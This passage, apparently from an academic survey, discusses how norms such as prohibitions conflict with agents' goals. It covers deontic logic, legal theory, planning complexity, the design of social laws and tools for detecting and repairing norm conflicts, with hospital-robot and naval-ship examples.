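A square bracket includes the end point and a round bracket excludes it. A prohibition starts when the agent carries out a triggering action, so its timing depends on the plan. The same norm may therefore conflict with a goal in one plan but not in another.

In one plan, the agent detects shocks from time 1 to time 2. This triggers the three-unit ban on building a shelter, which runs from time 2 to time 5. Building takes two units in this version of the scenario, so the ban prevents the agent from finishing a shelter from time 4 up to time 7. The camp goal requires the shelter at time 15, which is outside that period, so the ban and the goal don't conflict. The agent builds the shelter from time 12 to time 14 without breaking the ban.

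The 2015 definition by Shams and colleagues had only the condition about effects, so the ban on building conflicted with the camp goal even if the ban expired long before the agent needed to build. The condition about times rules out this kind of false conflict, but other kinds remain.

One problem with the definition, as with the 2015 version, is that a prohibited action can contribute to a goal without being necessary for it, because another action can have the same effect. Suppose the medicine must be in the ward from minute 6 to minute 10, and leaving the pharmacy triggers a six-minute ban on riding the lift into the ward. The robot reaches the corridor at minute 1, so the ban runs from minute 1 to minute 7. The ride takes one minute, so the robot cannot complete it from minute 2 up to minute 8, which overlaps the period when the medicine must be in the ward. Riding the lift would also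 put the medicine there, so both conditions for a conflict hold. But the robot can take the ramp instead, arrive at minute 6 and satisfy both the norm and the goal.

The definition can yield a false conflict even when no other action would achieve the goal, because the agent may finish the action before the ban starts. Suppose the agent detects shocks at time 0, evacuates the area, secures it and builds the shelter from 11 to 13. At time 12 it starts a second check for shocks, which ends at 13 and triggers a new ban from 13 to 16. This ban rules out finishing a shelter from 15 up to 18. The camp goal requires the shelter at 15, so the definition yields a conflict. But the shelter is already standing, and the agent has achieved its goal without breaking either ban. Shams and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they write, in their explanation of the definition, that an agent in such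 a conflict cannot both satisfy the goal and comply.

The definition can also miss a norm that blocks the goal. Suppose we replace the ban on building with a ban on evacuating within three time units of detecting shocks. The agent must detect a shock before it can evacuate. If it starts detecting at time 0, it finishes at 1 and must wait until 4 to evacuate.

| Action | Earliest start | Earliest finish |
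|---|---|---|
| Detect shocks | 0 | 1 |
| Evacuate | 4 | 9 |
| Secure the area | 9 | 14 |
| Build the shelter | 14 | 16 |

The shelter is ready one time unit too late, so no plan that obeys the ban achieves the camp goal. Without the ban, the agent could finish at time 13. The definition still doesn't count this as a conflict, because evacuating the area meets neither of the goal's two requirements. It also misses the conflict caused by the hospital's ban on corridor K, because driving into the corridor doesn't put any medicine in the ward. The definition covers only actions that directly achieve part of the goal, but many indirect incompatibilities arise at an earlier step.

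Shams and colleagues chose a narrower definition because they wanted an agent that can explain its choice of plan to people, using such conflicts as arguments for and against the plan. They object that an approach without explicit conflicts must consider every path that satisfies a goal to link achieving it to breaking a norm. Their definition needs only one plan, one norm and one goal, and it identifies the effect and the times that cause the conflict. The landmark test gives the correct result in all the examples above if the model includes the relevant times, but it can take far more computation and produces only a yes or no answer.

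Deadlines make it harder to explain exactly why a goal is unachievable, because it might be out of reach for one reason at one time and for another reason later. Shams and colleagues therefore require the camp to be ready at exactly time 15, not at some point before then. If the hospital bans the lift and wants the medicine within four minutes, the robot cannot arrive at minute 2 because no route is that fast, even with the lift. It cannot arrive at minute 3 because of the ban. A full explanation of why the delivery fails includes both facts, but the hospital can remove only the ban.

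## How researchers have classified these conflicts

The terms "direct" and "indirect" come mainly from research on conflicts between two norms. In their survey, Santos and colleagues say that two norms conflict if fulfilling one violates the other. They write Op for an obligation to do p and Fp for a prohibition on doing p. These two norms conflict directly because they require and forbid the same action, and a program can detect the conflict by comparing the norms part by part. Oq and Fp conflict indirectly if q implies p. These norms name different actions, so detecting the conflict requires knowing how the actions are related in the application domain.

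Suppose the hospital obliges its robot to bring medicine to bed 3 and forbids it to bring medicine into ward W. Bed 3 is in ward W, so the robot cannot obey both norms, but their wording alone doesn't reveal the conflict. Santos and colleagues add in a shorter version of the survey that two obligations can also conflict indirectly if the agent cannot do what both require at the same time.

All the detection methods that Santos and colleagues describe compare only two norms at a time. They would miss a conflict that arises only when three norms combine, such as a duty to deliver the medicine and the bans on the lift and the ramp.

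### Ross's three kinds of overlap

The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross published an older scheme in 1958, and legal theorists still use it. According to Azevedo's *Uninormative conflicts in the general theory of normative conflicts*, the scheme compares the conditions under which two norms apply. The overlap is total-total if both norms apply in exactly the same cases. It is total-partial if one norm applies in all the other's cases and in others as well. It is partial-partial if the norms share some cases but each also has cases of its own. Two norms conflict only if they overlap and have incompatible consequences.

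Azevedo gives an example of partial-partial overlap. One norm requires moving vehicles to stop at a stop sign, and another forbids them from stopping near a government building. Most drivers can obey both norms, but a driver who reaches a stop sign near a government building cannot.

In *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts*, Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024) combine Ross's scheme with the terms used for multi-agent systems. They compare the behaviours that two norms regulate in the contexts where both norms apply. They call total-total overlap a direct conflict, total-partial overlap an indirect conflict, and partial-partial overlap an intersecting conflict.

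They then show that some of these are not real conflicts. If someone says "you must cook" and "you cannot cook vegetables", the listener can obey both by cooking something else. The same is true of "you must help cook" and "you cannot cook vegetables", which only partly overlap. But "you must help cook vegetables" does conflict with "you cannot cook vegetables", because anyone who helps cook vegetables takes part in what the speaker has forbidden. An obligation and a prohibition therefore conflict if the obligation is at least as specific as the prohibition.

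Many systems resolve indirect conflicts by giving priority to the more specific norm. Olson and colleagues call this strategy a red herring, because the cases where it seems to work contain no conflict. When norms do conflict, the more recent one takes priority in their calculus.

Much of this still holds if we replace the obligation with a goal. As before, S_g contains the states in which the agent has achieved its goal, and S_p contains the forbidden states. In the table, we assume that at least one plan achieves the goal.

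| Overlap | Sets | Effect on the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Total-total | S_g = S_p | Direct incompatibility |
| Total-partial, with the goal more specific | S_g ⊂ S_p | Direct incompatibility |
| Total-partial, with the ban more specific | S_p ⊂ S_g | Depends on the agent's plans |
| Partial-partial | Each set has states of its own | Depends on the agent's plans |
| None | No shared states | Depends on the agent's plans |

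In the last three rows, the goal and the prohibition are indirectly incompatible if no plan for the goal avoids the forbidden states, and compatible otherwise. A cook who is forbidden to cook vegetables can usually make something else, but not if the kitchen contains only vegetables, even though the logical relation between the goal and the prohibition is the same in both cases.

The last row differs most from Ross's scheme. The robot cannot be in ward W and corridor K at the same time, so no state that achieves the goal of being at W also violates the ban on being at K. Comparing the goal states with the banned states would therefore show no conflict, yet the ban makes the goal unachievable.

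### Conflicts that depend on the facts

Legal theorists also use the word "indirect" for conflicts that arise only because of the facts of a case. In *Are in concreto Antinomies Predictable?*, Feis discusses an example by Carlos Alchourrón in which drivers must stop at red lights and must not stop inside a military zone. A driver can obey both norms as long as there is no traffic light inside a military zone.

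Theorists disagree about whether anyone can predict such conflicts. Pierluigi Chiassoni thinks we can, by combining the conditions of the two norms on paper and seeing that they lead to incompatible duties. Riccardo Guastini thinks we can discover the conflict only when someone applies the norms to an actual case. Feis agrees with Guastini and suspects that the standard examples bias us, since they already specify which two norms will conflict. Azevedo disagrees, arguing that we can describe a conflicting case in the abstract even if it never occurs.

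David Martínez Zorrilla, whose classification Feis also discusses, distinguishes the traffic light case from one in which the agent only lacks the means to comply. Someone who has bought two things but can afford only one cannot meet both obligations to pay. The obligations are compatible, and more money would remove the problem. This is the legal example closest to an indirect incompatibility, which can also disappear when the agent gains an ability or resource.

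For a robot, the answer to the dispute depends on what its designers know. If their model includes the hospital's map, they can work out before the robot starts that a ban on K will prevent the delivery. If the map is missing or out of date, they may know that a ban on a place could block some delivery, but not which deliveries will fail.

### What changes when one side is a goal

The usual test for a conflict between two norms is whether an agent can comply with both. Hill (1987) explains this test in *A Functional Taxonomy of Normative Conflict*. For each norm, we write a sentence stating that the agent has obeyed it, and the norms conflict if the two sentences cannot both be true. To test for a conflict between a norm and a goal, we can replace one of the sentences with "the agent has achieved its goal".

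However, a goal does not bind anyone. An agent that is both obliged and forbidden to deliver the medicine breaks a norm whatever it does. If delivery is forbidden and is only the agent's goal, the agent can stay in the pharmacy without breaking a norm. A goal resembles a permission in this respect. Santos and colleagues report that some researchers speak of a conflict only between an obligation and a prohibition. These researchers call a clash between a permission and a prohibition an inconsistency, because the agent can avoid a violation by not using the permission. But an agent that gives up a goal loses something it was trying to achieve. And if the goal comes from an order that the agent has a duty to obey, dropping it is also a violation, so the problem becomes a conflict between two norms.

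Hill argues that the joint-compliance test is too narrow, and that norms also conflict when one interferes with the purpose of another. For example, a government may offer households tax credits for saving energy while deregulating natural gas to lower its price. A household can claim the credit and buy the cheaper gas without breaking any rule, but the lower price encourages it to use more energy. Hill's classification therefore considers goals, but the lawmaker's rather than the agent's. If the hospital bought its robot to deliver medicine and then closed the corridor to it, the ban would frustrate the hospital's own purpose as well as the robot's goal, so the hospital would have a reason to change the norm.

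Goals also differ from the behaviours in these examples because an agent achieves them over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) distinguishes "goal norms", which apply only to the states in which a course of action ends, from "process norms", which also apply to the states the agent passes through. ("Goal" here refers to the end state, not to what the agent wants.) If we judge the robot's delivery only by its end state, a ban on the corridor has no effect, because the robot ends up in the ward. This kind of indirect incompatibility therefore appears only if norms cover the whole process.

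The encyclopedia also gives a formula for two obligations that an agent cannot fulfil together in its circumstances:

Op ∧ Oq ∧ ¬◇(p ∧ q),

where ◇ means "it is possible that". Its example is a person who has agreed to meet someone for lunch but must take a choking child to hospital. The two duties do not contradict each other, and on another day the person could fulfil both. To describe the robot in the same way, let p be "the robot is never at K" and q be "the medicine reaches W". Since q is a goal, we drop Oq, and ◇ has to mean "the agent has a plan that makes this true". The norm and the goal are incompatible if ◇q is true but ◇(p ∧ q) is false. Logical implication between p and q cannot settle this, because the answer depends on which plans the robot has.

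Neither Santos and colleagues nor Olson and colleagues apply the terms "direct" and "indirect" to conflicts between a norm and a goal. Shams and colleagues define conflicts between prohibitions and goals, but they give a single definition for all of them. Applying the two terms to norms and goals therefore extends their usual meaning, and it changes which conflicts count as direct. A robot's obligation to bring medicine to bed 3 conflicts indirectly with a ban on medicine in ward W, because finding the conflict requires knowing that bed 3 is in ward W. If bringing medicine to bed 3 is instead the robot's goal, the conflict is direct, because every state that achieves the goal is forbidden.

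### Whether a ban on the means is a ban on the end

If the robot cannot deliver the medicine without entering the corridor, and the hospital forbids it to enter the corridor, has the hospital also forbidden the delivery? In standard deontic logic, the best-known formal logic of obligation, the answer is yes if the link between the two is strong enough. Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017), in *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective*, define Fp, "p is forbidden", as O¬p, "it is obligatory that not p". The rule is then:

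If ⊢ g → p, then ⊢ Fp → Fg.

The symbol ⊢ means that the logic proves what follows it. The derivation takes five steps:

1. Assume ⊢ g → p. Achieving the goal g necessarily involves p.
2. Then ⊢ ¬p → ¬g. Without p, there is no g.
3. Then ⊢ O(¬p → ¬g), because in this logic everything provable is obligatory.
4. Then ⊢ O¬p → O¬g, because an axiom of the logic allows us to distribute O over an implication.
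5. By the definition of F, this is ⊢ Fp → Fg.

Olson and colleagues derive the same rule and call it inheritance for prohibitions.

Taken literally, the rule does not apply to the hospital, because the robot's need to go through K is a fact about the building and not a theorem of logic. To get the same result, we have to use the logic's semantics, in which something is obligatory if it is true in every acceptable world. Suppose every acceptable world has the same corridors and a robot with the same abilities. The robot never enters K in any of these worlds, so it never delivers the medicine, and delivering it is therefore forbidden.

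This argument shows only that delivery by this robot in this building is forbidden, and even that no longer follows if the hospital opens a second corridor. It is not forbidden for the medicine to be in the ward, because in some acceptable worlds a nurse carries it there. The argument therefore does less than it seems to do to erase the difference between direct and indirect incompatibility, which would disappear if every ban on a required condition became a ban on the goal.

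The Good Samaritan paradox, which Arthur Prior published in 1958, is a standard objection to this kind of inference. In the encyclopedia's version, Jones ought to help Smith, who has been robbed. Helping the robbed Smith implies that Smith was robbed, so it seems to follow that Smith ought to have been robbed. We can also state the problem as a prohibition. Robbing Smith is forbidden, and Jones can help the robbed Smith only if Smith has been robbed, so by the same inference Jones is forbidden to help him.

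One reply is that the duty to help is conditional. Pigozzi and van der Torre represent it by ranking the possible outcomes:

no robbery and no help > robbery and help > robbery and no help.

In the best outcome, there is no robbery and nobody needs help. Once the robbery has happened, the best outcome still available is the one in which Jones helps, so helping is obligatory given the robbery.

The reply also shows why the robot's case is different. Smith's robbery is over before Jones can act, and none of Jones's plans includes robbing Smith, so a ban on robbery leaves Jones free to help. The robot, however, still has to enter the corridor itself. The inference from means to end is much more convincing when the forbidden means is something the agent still has to do.

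Another well-known objection, also from Alf Ross, is that an obligation to mail a letter implies an obligation to mail it or burn it, which sounds as if burning the letter would be one way to comply. Pigozzi and van der Torre say that researchers typically blame the ordinary meaning of "or", which suggests a free choice that the logical symbol does not. Some logicians instead reject the rule that allows the inference. The paradox is also less troubling when we state it as a prohibition. If it is forbidden to leave the letter unmailed, then it is forbidden to leave it both unmailed and unburned, which is odd but does not suggest that burning it is acceptable.

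Olson and colleagues keep the rule but allow exceptions. Suppose the hospital bans the robot from the corridor and later says that it may deliver medicine. If delivering medicine counts as a specific way of entering the corridor, the later statement creates an exception for deliveries, and the ban still applies to other trips. If the hospital makes the statements in the opposite order, the ban applies to deliveries too. Giving priority to the later statement makes sense when one speaker has changed their mind, but less so when a doctor orders the delivery and a fire safety officer imposes the ban. Olson and colleagues leave conflicts between authorities to future work.

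An agent that always obeys will not attempt the delivery, whether or not the delivery is itself forbidden. But an agent that weighs penalties might count one for entering the corridor and another for the delivery this makes possible, thereby counting a single violation twice. It is safer to record only the hospital's ban and note that all the robot's current plans break it.

### Conflicts among operational constraints

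Jones, Wray and Laird (2025), in *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints*, take a broader approach, treating laws, norms, operating procedures and goals all as constraints and sorting conflicts by cause. The robot examples in this table do not come from the paper.

| Category | Cause | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsatisfiability | What the constraints logically entail is contradictory | Bring medicine to bed 3; no medicine in ward W |
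| – Infeasibility | Two constraints contradict each other directly | Bring medicine to W; no medicine in W |
| – Incommensurability | The constraints appeal to values with no common measure | Deliver quickly; respect patients' privacy |
| Mutual exclusivity | The constraints are coherent, but no available action satisfies them all | Bring medicine to W; never enter K |
| – Resource contention | Required actions compete for time, space or another limited resource | Two urgent deliveries at the same moment |
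| – Causal preclusion | Satisfying one constraint makes another impossible | Secure an area; keep it accessible |
| Uncertainty | The agent lacks knowledge, or outcomes depend on chance | Deliver by noon; a ban may or may not end by then |

Jones and colleagues use "infeasibility" for constraints that contradict each other whatever the agent can do. The name is confusing because in ordinary English it would suit a delivery that no available route allows.

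Direct incompatibilities fall under unsatisfiability. They count as infeasibility, a narrower category, if the norm forbids exactly what the goal requires, but not if the goal only implies the forbidden condition, as with bed 3. Indirect incompatibilities fall under mutual exclusivity. Cutting off access to an area by securing it is a clear case of causal preclusion, but the corridor ban is harder to classify. It involves no shortage of resources, and calling it causal preclusion stretches the term, because entering the corridor is itself the violation and not just a cause of one. The ban still fits the general definition of mutual exclusivity.

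Jones and colleagues argue that designers can often deal with unsatisfiable constraints when writing them. The researchers concentrate on conflicts that arise from the situation, because nobody can anticipate every way constraints will interact with an open world. Their examples concern an uncrewed naval ship whose software acts as its captain.

In one scenario, the ship has urgent orders to return to base. At 20 nautical miles from port, the crew discovers that a sailor has fallen overboard somewhere between 5 and 15 miles back. The ship has enough fuel to go back 10 miles and still reach port. If the sailor is within that distance, the crew can carry out the rescue and return to base, but otherwise they have to choose between the two. Whether the orders conflict with the duty to rescue depends only on the sailor's position.

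Jones and colleagues simulated the scenario 1,000 times with policies that weighed the rescue against the return. Under some policies, the ship turned for home after it had spotted the sailor. This violates a widely held norm that rescue becomes a duty once the rescuer has seen the person. A policy under which the ship turned back when fuel ran low, except during a rescue, performed almost as well overall, and the ship never abandoned a sailor it had spotted.

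Their classification of this case is puzzling. In the appendix, they call it a conflict between a goal or order and a duty, and say that competition for resources complicates the conflict but is not its main source. Yet with more fuel the ship could do both, which by their definitions points to resource contention. The categories in the table describe why a conflict arises, and "goal against duty" only identifies what is in conflict. The table also treats goals as one more kind of constraint, so it does not show that an agent may be free to drop a goal but not a duty.

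In another scenario, pirates attack four merchant ships at once, and the naval ship can reach only one of them in time. It has the same duty to all four, so ranking its duties by importance does not help. Azevedo discusses the same kind of conflict in law, where a single norm can require a doctor to treat two heart-attack patients at once. Jones and colleagues tested three strategies for the naval ship: defend the nearest merchant, the one with the highest ransom value, or the one where intervening would save the most ransom on average. The last strategy did best over 1,000 simulations. It did worse when two of the merchants had water cannons and the naval ship ignored a message about them, because it sometimes protected ships that could defend themselves.

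In the last scenario, the ship has to stop a pirate attack and inspect an unidentified object adrift in the shipping lane. If it deals with the pirates first, it may never find the object again. Jones and colleagues propose that the ship send an aerial drone, normally used to track lifeboats, to mark the object with a beacon. The ship can then fight off the pirates before inspecting the object. They did not simulate this solution, but it illustrates how an agent can resolve a mutual exclusivity by finding a new use for equipment it already has.

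## Checking norms against goals before a system runs

If designers discover before the system runs that a norm blocks a goal, they can still change the norm, the goal or the agent's options. Oren, van Riemsdijk and Vasconcelos, in *Preferences, Paths, Power, Goals and Norms*, observe that a conflict at this stage means the system was specified incorrectly. Once the system is running, the agents have to weigh the penalty for violating a norm against their goals.

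### The basic test

To check a goal against a set of norms, a designer needs a model of the agent's starting state and actions. The test then has four steps:

1. Search for a plan with no norms in force. If there is none, stop, because the goal is unachievable anyway.
2. Delete every forbidden action and every step into a forbidden state.
3. Search again. Any plan found now is compliant. If there is none, the norms and the goal are incompatible.
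4. If they are incompatible, check whether any goal state is permitted. If so, the incompatibility is indirect, and otherwise it is direct.

Suppose the hospital bans its robot from corridor K. The first search finds the lift and ramp routes. Step 2 deletes only the move from P to K, but without that move the second search cannot get beyond P. The norms allow medicine in the ward, so the incompatibility is indirect.

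The designer deletes the prohibited steps only in the model, so the test works for soft norms as well as hard ones. Running the test once with all the norms in force also detects prohibitions that block the goal only in combination.

To handle deadlines and temporary bans, we can treat each combination of a place and a minute as a separate state. With five places and a five-minute deadline, there are 30 states, because each place has one for every minute from 0 to 5. If the hospital bans the robot from L before minute 4, we delete only the states for L at minutes 0 to 3. The search then finds the plan in which the robot waits in the corridor.

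### Why the test can be slow

The test is fast on an explicit map, even one of a hospital with thousands of rooms. A standard search examines each state and each move at most once, so its running time grows in proportion to the size of the map.

Planning languages such as STRIPS, however, list facts and actions instead of states, and every combination of facts is a possible state. If a hospital has 50 doors that can each be open or closed, a designer can describe them with 50 facts and 100 actions, but the doors alone have 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about 1.1 quadrillion.

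Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete for problems described in this way. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input, however long the computation takes. A PSPACE-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class. Bylander's result holds even if no action has more than two preconditions, as Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) recount in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1*.

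The standard proof turns a computation with limited memory into a planning problem. Facts record the machine's internal state, the position of its read-write head and the contents of each memory cell. Each action carries out one step of the program at one position, and the goal is for the machine to accept its input. A planner that could always quickly determine whether a plan exists could therefore quickly determine whether any such machine accepts its input.

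Checking a norm against a goal is just as hard as planning. We can take any planning problem, add an action that achieves the goal immediately from any state, and then forbid that action. The new problem always has a plan, but it has one that obeys the ban exactly when the original problem had a plan. A fast method for checking norms against goals would therefore also be a fast method for planning.

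These results concern the worst case, and planners solve many large problems in practice. But if a planner runs out of time, it is still unknown whether a compliant plan exists or whether the norm blocks the goal.

### Useful social laws

The basic test considers only one agent. When several agents share a space, norms also have to stop them from getting in each other's way. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, studied how a designer could choose such norms in advance. One of their examples was a plan to fill a building at Stanford with about 100 mobile robots, each programmed by a different member of the department. No programmer could foresee all the interactions, and robots that negotiated at every encounter might have little time for anything else. A rule such as "keep to the right" would prevent head-on collisions without negotiation.

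A social law also has to let the robots reach their destinations. Shoham and Tennenholtz illustrated this with robots on a square grid. Under their first traffic law, all the robots follow a single winding loop through every square. They never collide, and each one eventually reaches its destination. But on a 100-by-100 grid, a robot whose destination is the square just behind it has to travel 9,999 steps.

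Their second law assumes that robots can detect others one square away. It divides the grid into blocks separated by one-way lanes, and at junctions the robot that arrives first goes first. In a variant of this law, a robot that would need t time units on an empty grid needs about ct on a shared one, where c is the time it takes to move one square from a standstill. If c is 1.5, sharing the grid makes the trip take about 50% longer. This holds only if the grid is large compared with the number of robots.

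In their general model, a constraint is a pair (a, φ) that forbids action a in every state where the condition φ is true. A social law is a set of constraints, with at most one for each action. The designer also chooses a set of focal states that every agent should be able to move between. A law is useful if, for any two focal states s₁ and s₂, an agent in s₁ has a legal plan that is certain to reach s₂, whatever the other agents do within the law. The plan specifies an action for each state instead of a fixed sequence of actions, because other agents may affect which state the agent ends up in.

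For an agent acting alone, a new ban can only remove plans. In a shared system, a ban also restricts the other agents, so it can make a goal achievable. Suppose two hospital robots cannot pass each other in the lift or on the ramp. If the hospital reserves the lift for trips to the ward and the ramp for trips back, each robot loses one route in each direction but no longer risks meeting the other head-on. According to Shoham and Tennenholtz, a stricter law makes the effects of an agent's actions more predictable but leaves it fewer actions to choose from.

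The Useful Social Law Problem is to find a useful law for a given system of agents and set of focal states, or to report that none exists. It is NP-complete, so a computer can check a proposed law in polynomial time, but computer scientists do not expect any algorithm to find one in polynomial time in every case.

Writing laws for many agents is NP-complete and planning for one agent is PSPACE-complete. NP is contained in PSPACE, but this doesn't mean that writing laws is easier, because the two results measure problem size differently. Shoham and Tennenholtz measure it by the number of states, whereas Bylander measures it by the length of a description that may stand for exponentially many states. Checking one law is easy once all the states are listed, but the number of possible laws can still be enormous.

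Shoham and Tennenholtz also found conditions under which the problem becomes polynomial. The number of possible transitions from each state must grow no faster than the logarithm of the number of states, n. The number of focal states must stay below a fixed limit, each plan must always pass through the same sequence of states, and no plan may take more than O(log n / log log n) steps. If any of the last three conditions is dropped, the problem is NP-complete again. The limit on plan length is severe. For a million states, log n / log log n is only about 5 with base-2 logarithms, although the theorem allows any constant multiple of it. Shoham and Tennenholtz don't say how often real systems meet these conditions, but they point out that a designer needs to find a law only once, so a slow calculation may be acceptable.

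### Software that checks and writes social laws

Karpas, Shleyfman and Tennenholtz (2017), in *Automated Verification of Social Law Robustness in STRIPS*, applied modern planning software to social laws. In their running example, technicians share tools to repair machines. A law requires them to return each tool to the toolbox after use, but one technician may hold tool A while waiting for tool B, and another may hold B while waiting for A. Limiting each technician to one tool at a time prevents this deadlock, but it would also make it impossible to repair a machine that needed two tools at once. Designers therefore have to check for blocked goals as well as for interference between agents.

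Karpas and colleagues call a law robust if all the agents achieve their goals whenever each follows a plan that would work on its own, regardless of the order in which they take their turns. The first step in verifying this is the basic test of whether each agent has a plan under the law. Their program then builds a planning problem whose solution is a set of plans that each work alone but lead to a failed action or a deadlock when combined. The law is robust if this problem has no solution; otherwise, the solution shows the designer what can go wrong.

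They tried ten laws for a domain in which drivers use trucks to deliver packages. In the original version, one driver could load another's package and never unload it. The first law therefore allowed drivers to use only the trucks and packages mentioned in their own goals. But some drivers' goals mentioned packages but no truck, so the law made their deliveries impossible. This is an indirect incompatibility because the law didn't forbid the deliveries themselves.

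Finding a failure takes different software from proving that none exists. On 20 problems from the driver domain with no special law, a general-purpose planner found a failure in 13, while the best of three planners designed to prove that no plan exists settled 3. Under the final, robust law, the general-purpose planner settled 4 and the best specialised planner 16. A designer who runs the basic test faces a similar choice of planner, because a blocked goal is a planning problem with no solution.

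Nir, Shleyfman and Karpas (2020), in *Automated Synthesis of Social Laws in STRIPS*, went on to have a program write the laws. It starts with no actions forbidden, forbids one more at a time and checks each resulting law. With |A| actions there are 2^|A| possible laws, so the program uses two methods to avoid checking most of them.

When a law fails, the counterexample lists the actions that led to the failure. Any robust law has to ban at least one of them, so the program considers only those actions for the next ban. In one illustration, this reduces the options from 800 to 30. The program also records every set of bans that leaves an agent without a plan. Adding more bans cannot give the agent a plan, so the program does not need to call a planner to reject a law that contains one of these sets.

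Nir and colleagues tested eight versions of the program on 91 problems. Of these, 22 were solved by at least one version, either by finding a robust law or by proving that none existed. For these 22 problems, the program generated 51,965 candidate laws. Planners showed that 10,623 of them blocked some agent's goal, and the program rejected another 7,783 because they contained a set of bans already known to block one. More than a third of the candidates therefore failed the basic test before any check for interference.

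The program's laws also differed greatly in how much they banned. For one air-travel problem, a version that tried shorter laws first found a robust law with 4 bans, while another version returned one with 48. In *Minimal Social Laws*, Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (1998) argue for laws with as few constraints as possible, because such laws give an agent more room to adapt when its abilities or goals change.

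Later work has extended these tools to check laws in domains with numerical quantities (Nir, Shleyfman and Karpas, *Automated Verification of Social Laws in Numeric Settings*) and to search for a law with machine learning (*Learning-Based Synthesis of Social Laws in STRIPS*).

### Comparing norms in pairs

Another approach compares norms with one another instead of searching for plans. *Indirect Normative Conflict*, by da Silva, Braga and Zahn, presents OnCheckIn, a conflict checker that uses an ontology, a structured description of the domain and how its parts are related. In the paper's example, one norm requires attendees to be silent during talks, and another permits students to ask questions during classes. These norms mention different people, events and actions, but the program can detect a conflict if the ontology records that students are attendees, that classes are talks and that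 nobody can be silent and ask questions at the same time.

The program first rewrites general norms as specific ones. A norm for a whole organisation becomes a norm for each of its roles, and a norm for a role becomes a norm for each agent that can play it. The program then takes each pair of norms that apply to the same agent in the same context at overlapping times, and checks whether the actions they regulate are the same or related in one of four ways:

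| Relation | Meaning | Example of a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Refinement | One action is a way of doing another | A plane must fly but must not move |
| Composition | One action is part of another | An agent must govern a system but must not apply sanctions |
| Orthogonality | An agent cannot do both at once | A plane must fly and must taxi |
| Dependency | One action must come before another | An agent must apply sanctions but must not look for violations |

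*Detecting Normative Indirect Conflicts*, by Zahn and da Silva, extends their earlier Conflict Checker to norms about states. The new version uses the preconditions and effects of actions, as STRIPS does. For example, a plane is ready only when it is loaded and fuelled. If one norm requires the plane to be ready and another forbids loading it, the program looks for another action that would put the cargo on board. If there is none, or if other norms forbid every such action, it reports a conflict.

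We can check a goal in this way by writing it as an obligation. An obligation to bring medicine to W conflicts with a ban on both moves that end there, and the Conflict Checker can detect this because it checks all the actions with the required effect. But it checks only one action back. The robot must be at K before it can reach L or R, and at L or R before it can reach W. To detect that a ban on K blocks the delivery, the program would have to follow this chain, as a planner does. A designer could add to the ontology that the delivery depends on K, but only after finding the problem without the program.

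Zahn and da Silva acknowledge that pairwise comparison also misses some conflicts among three or more norms, and say they are looking for a way to analyse several norms at once without making the problem intractable. In their example, a plane is always either flying or taxiing, so forbidding both leaves it no permitted state. Their program does not detect this because it would need information about all the system's possible states. A conflict may also depend on quantities that are not in the ontology, such as how long the ramp takes.

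Pairwise comparison takes much less computation, though. A set of 100 norms has only 4,950 pairs, and the program can report which two norms conflict and why. The comparison also doesn't require the agent's starting state. This makes it a reasonable way to find badly written norms, but finding no conflict does not show that an agent can achieve its goal.

### Reconsidering goals before acting

Both approaches assume that the goals and norms are fixed before the search begins, but an agent's own actions can activate new norms. Pardo and Straßer give the example of an agent that wants to meet a friend at a party. At home, its only goal is to meet the friend, so it may plan to go straight to the party. When it arrives, the norm that guests ought to bring snacks applies, but the shop is already closed and the agent can no longer comply.

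A typical BDI agent can make this mistake, because it considers the new goal only after carrying out its plan. An agent that monitors its progress and replans after each action can make it too. Pardo and Straßer's method adds a simulation before the agent acts:

1. Work out the agent's goals in its present state.
2. Find a plan for them.
3. Predict the state that the plan leads to.
4. Work out which goals the agent would have in that state, and revise the plan if it does not satisfy them.

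In the example, the simulation reveals that the agent would be at the party with no snacks and no way to get any. The planner can then find the plan of buying snacks first. If s is the state at the end of a plan and β(s) is the set of goals that the agent has in s, the plan is a solution when

s ⊨ β(s),

which means that every goal in β(s) is true in s. If the shop were already closed, no plan would satisfy this condition, and the agent would find out while still at home.

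Under this definition, only the final state counts. If the hospital forbids the robot to be in corridor K, the robot satisfies that norm again when it reaches the ward, so a plan through the corridor would qualify as a solution. To prevent this, a designer can add the fact "the robot has entered K", which stays true once it becomes true, and a norm requiring it to be false. The method also assumes that the agent knows its present state completely and that each action has a predictable effect, so it can prevent foreseeable violations but not, for example, one caused by a shop closing early.

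### Repairing the specification

When a norm blocks a goal, designers may not need to abolish it. Kollingbaum, Vasconcelos and colleagues, in *Conflict Resolution in Norm-Regulated Environments via Unification and Constraints*, narrow one norm just enough to remove its overlap with another, which they call curtailment. In their example, agents move blocks, and shift(X, Y, Z) means moving block X from the top of block Y to the top of block Z. One norm forbids moving block a at all:

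F shift(X, Y, Z), where X = a.

Another permits moving block a from block r:

P shift(X, Y, Z), where X = a and Y = r.

The program checks whether some choice of X, Y and Z satisfies both sets of constraints while both norms are active. Here, both apply whenever an agent moves a from r. To resolve the conflict, the program adds the opposite of one of the permission's constraints to the prohibition. Adding Y ≠ r gives

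F shift(X, Y, Z), where X = a and Y ≠ r.

Agents may now move block a from r but not from anywhere else, so most of the original ban remains. The program could also remove the conflict by adding X ≠ a, but the prohibition would then apply only to blocks that both are and are not a, so it would never apply. The method works for numbers too. If a permission covers values above 50 and a prohibition covers values below 100, the program can limit the prohibition to values of 50 or less. Kollingbaum and colleagues do not discuss how to decide which of the two norms to narrow.

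Curtailment starts from two conflicting norms, but when a norm conflicts with a goal, we first have to find out which part of the norm blocks the goal. One method is to give each forbidden step a weight of 1 and every other step a weight of 0, and ask a planner for the plan with the lowest total weight. The norm would have to allow the forbidden steps in that plan. For the hospital robot, the only such step is the one into K. The hospital could limit the ban to robots that are not carrying medicine. However, a robot that always carried a box of medicine could then use the corridor at any time, so it would be safer to allow only trips that deliver medicine to the ward.

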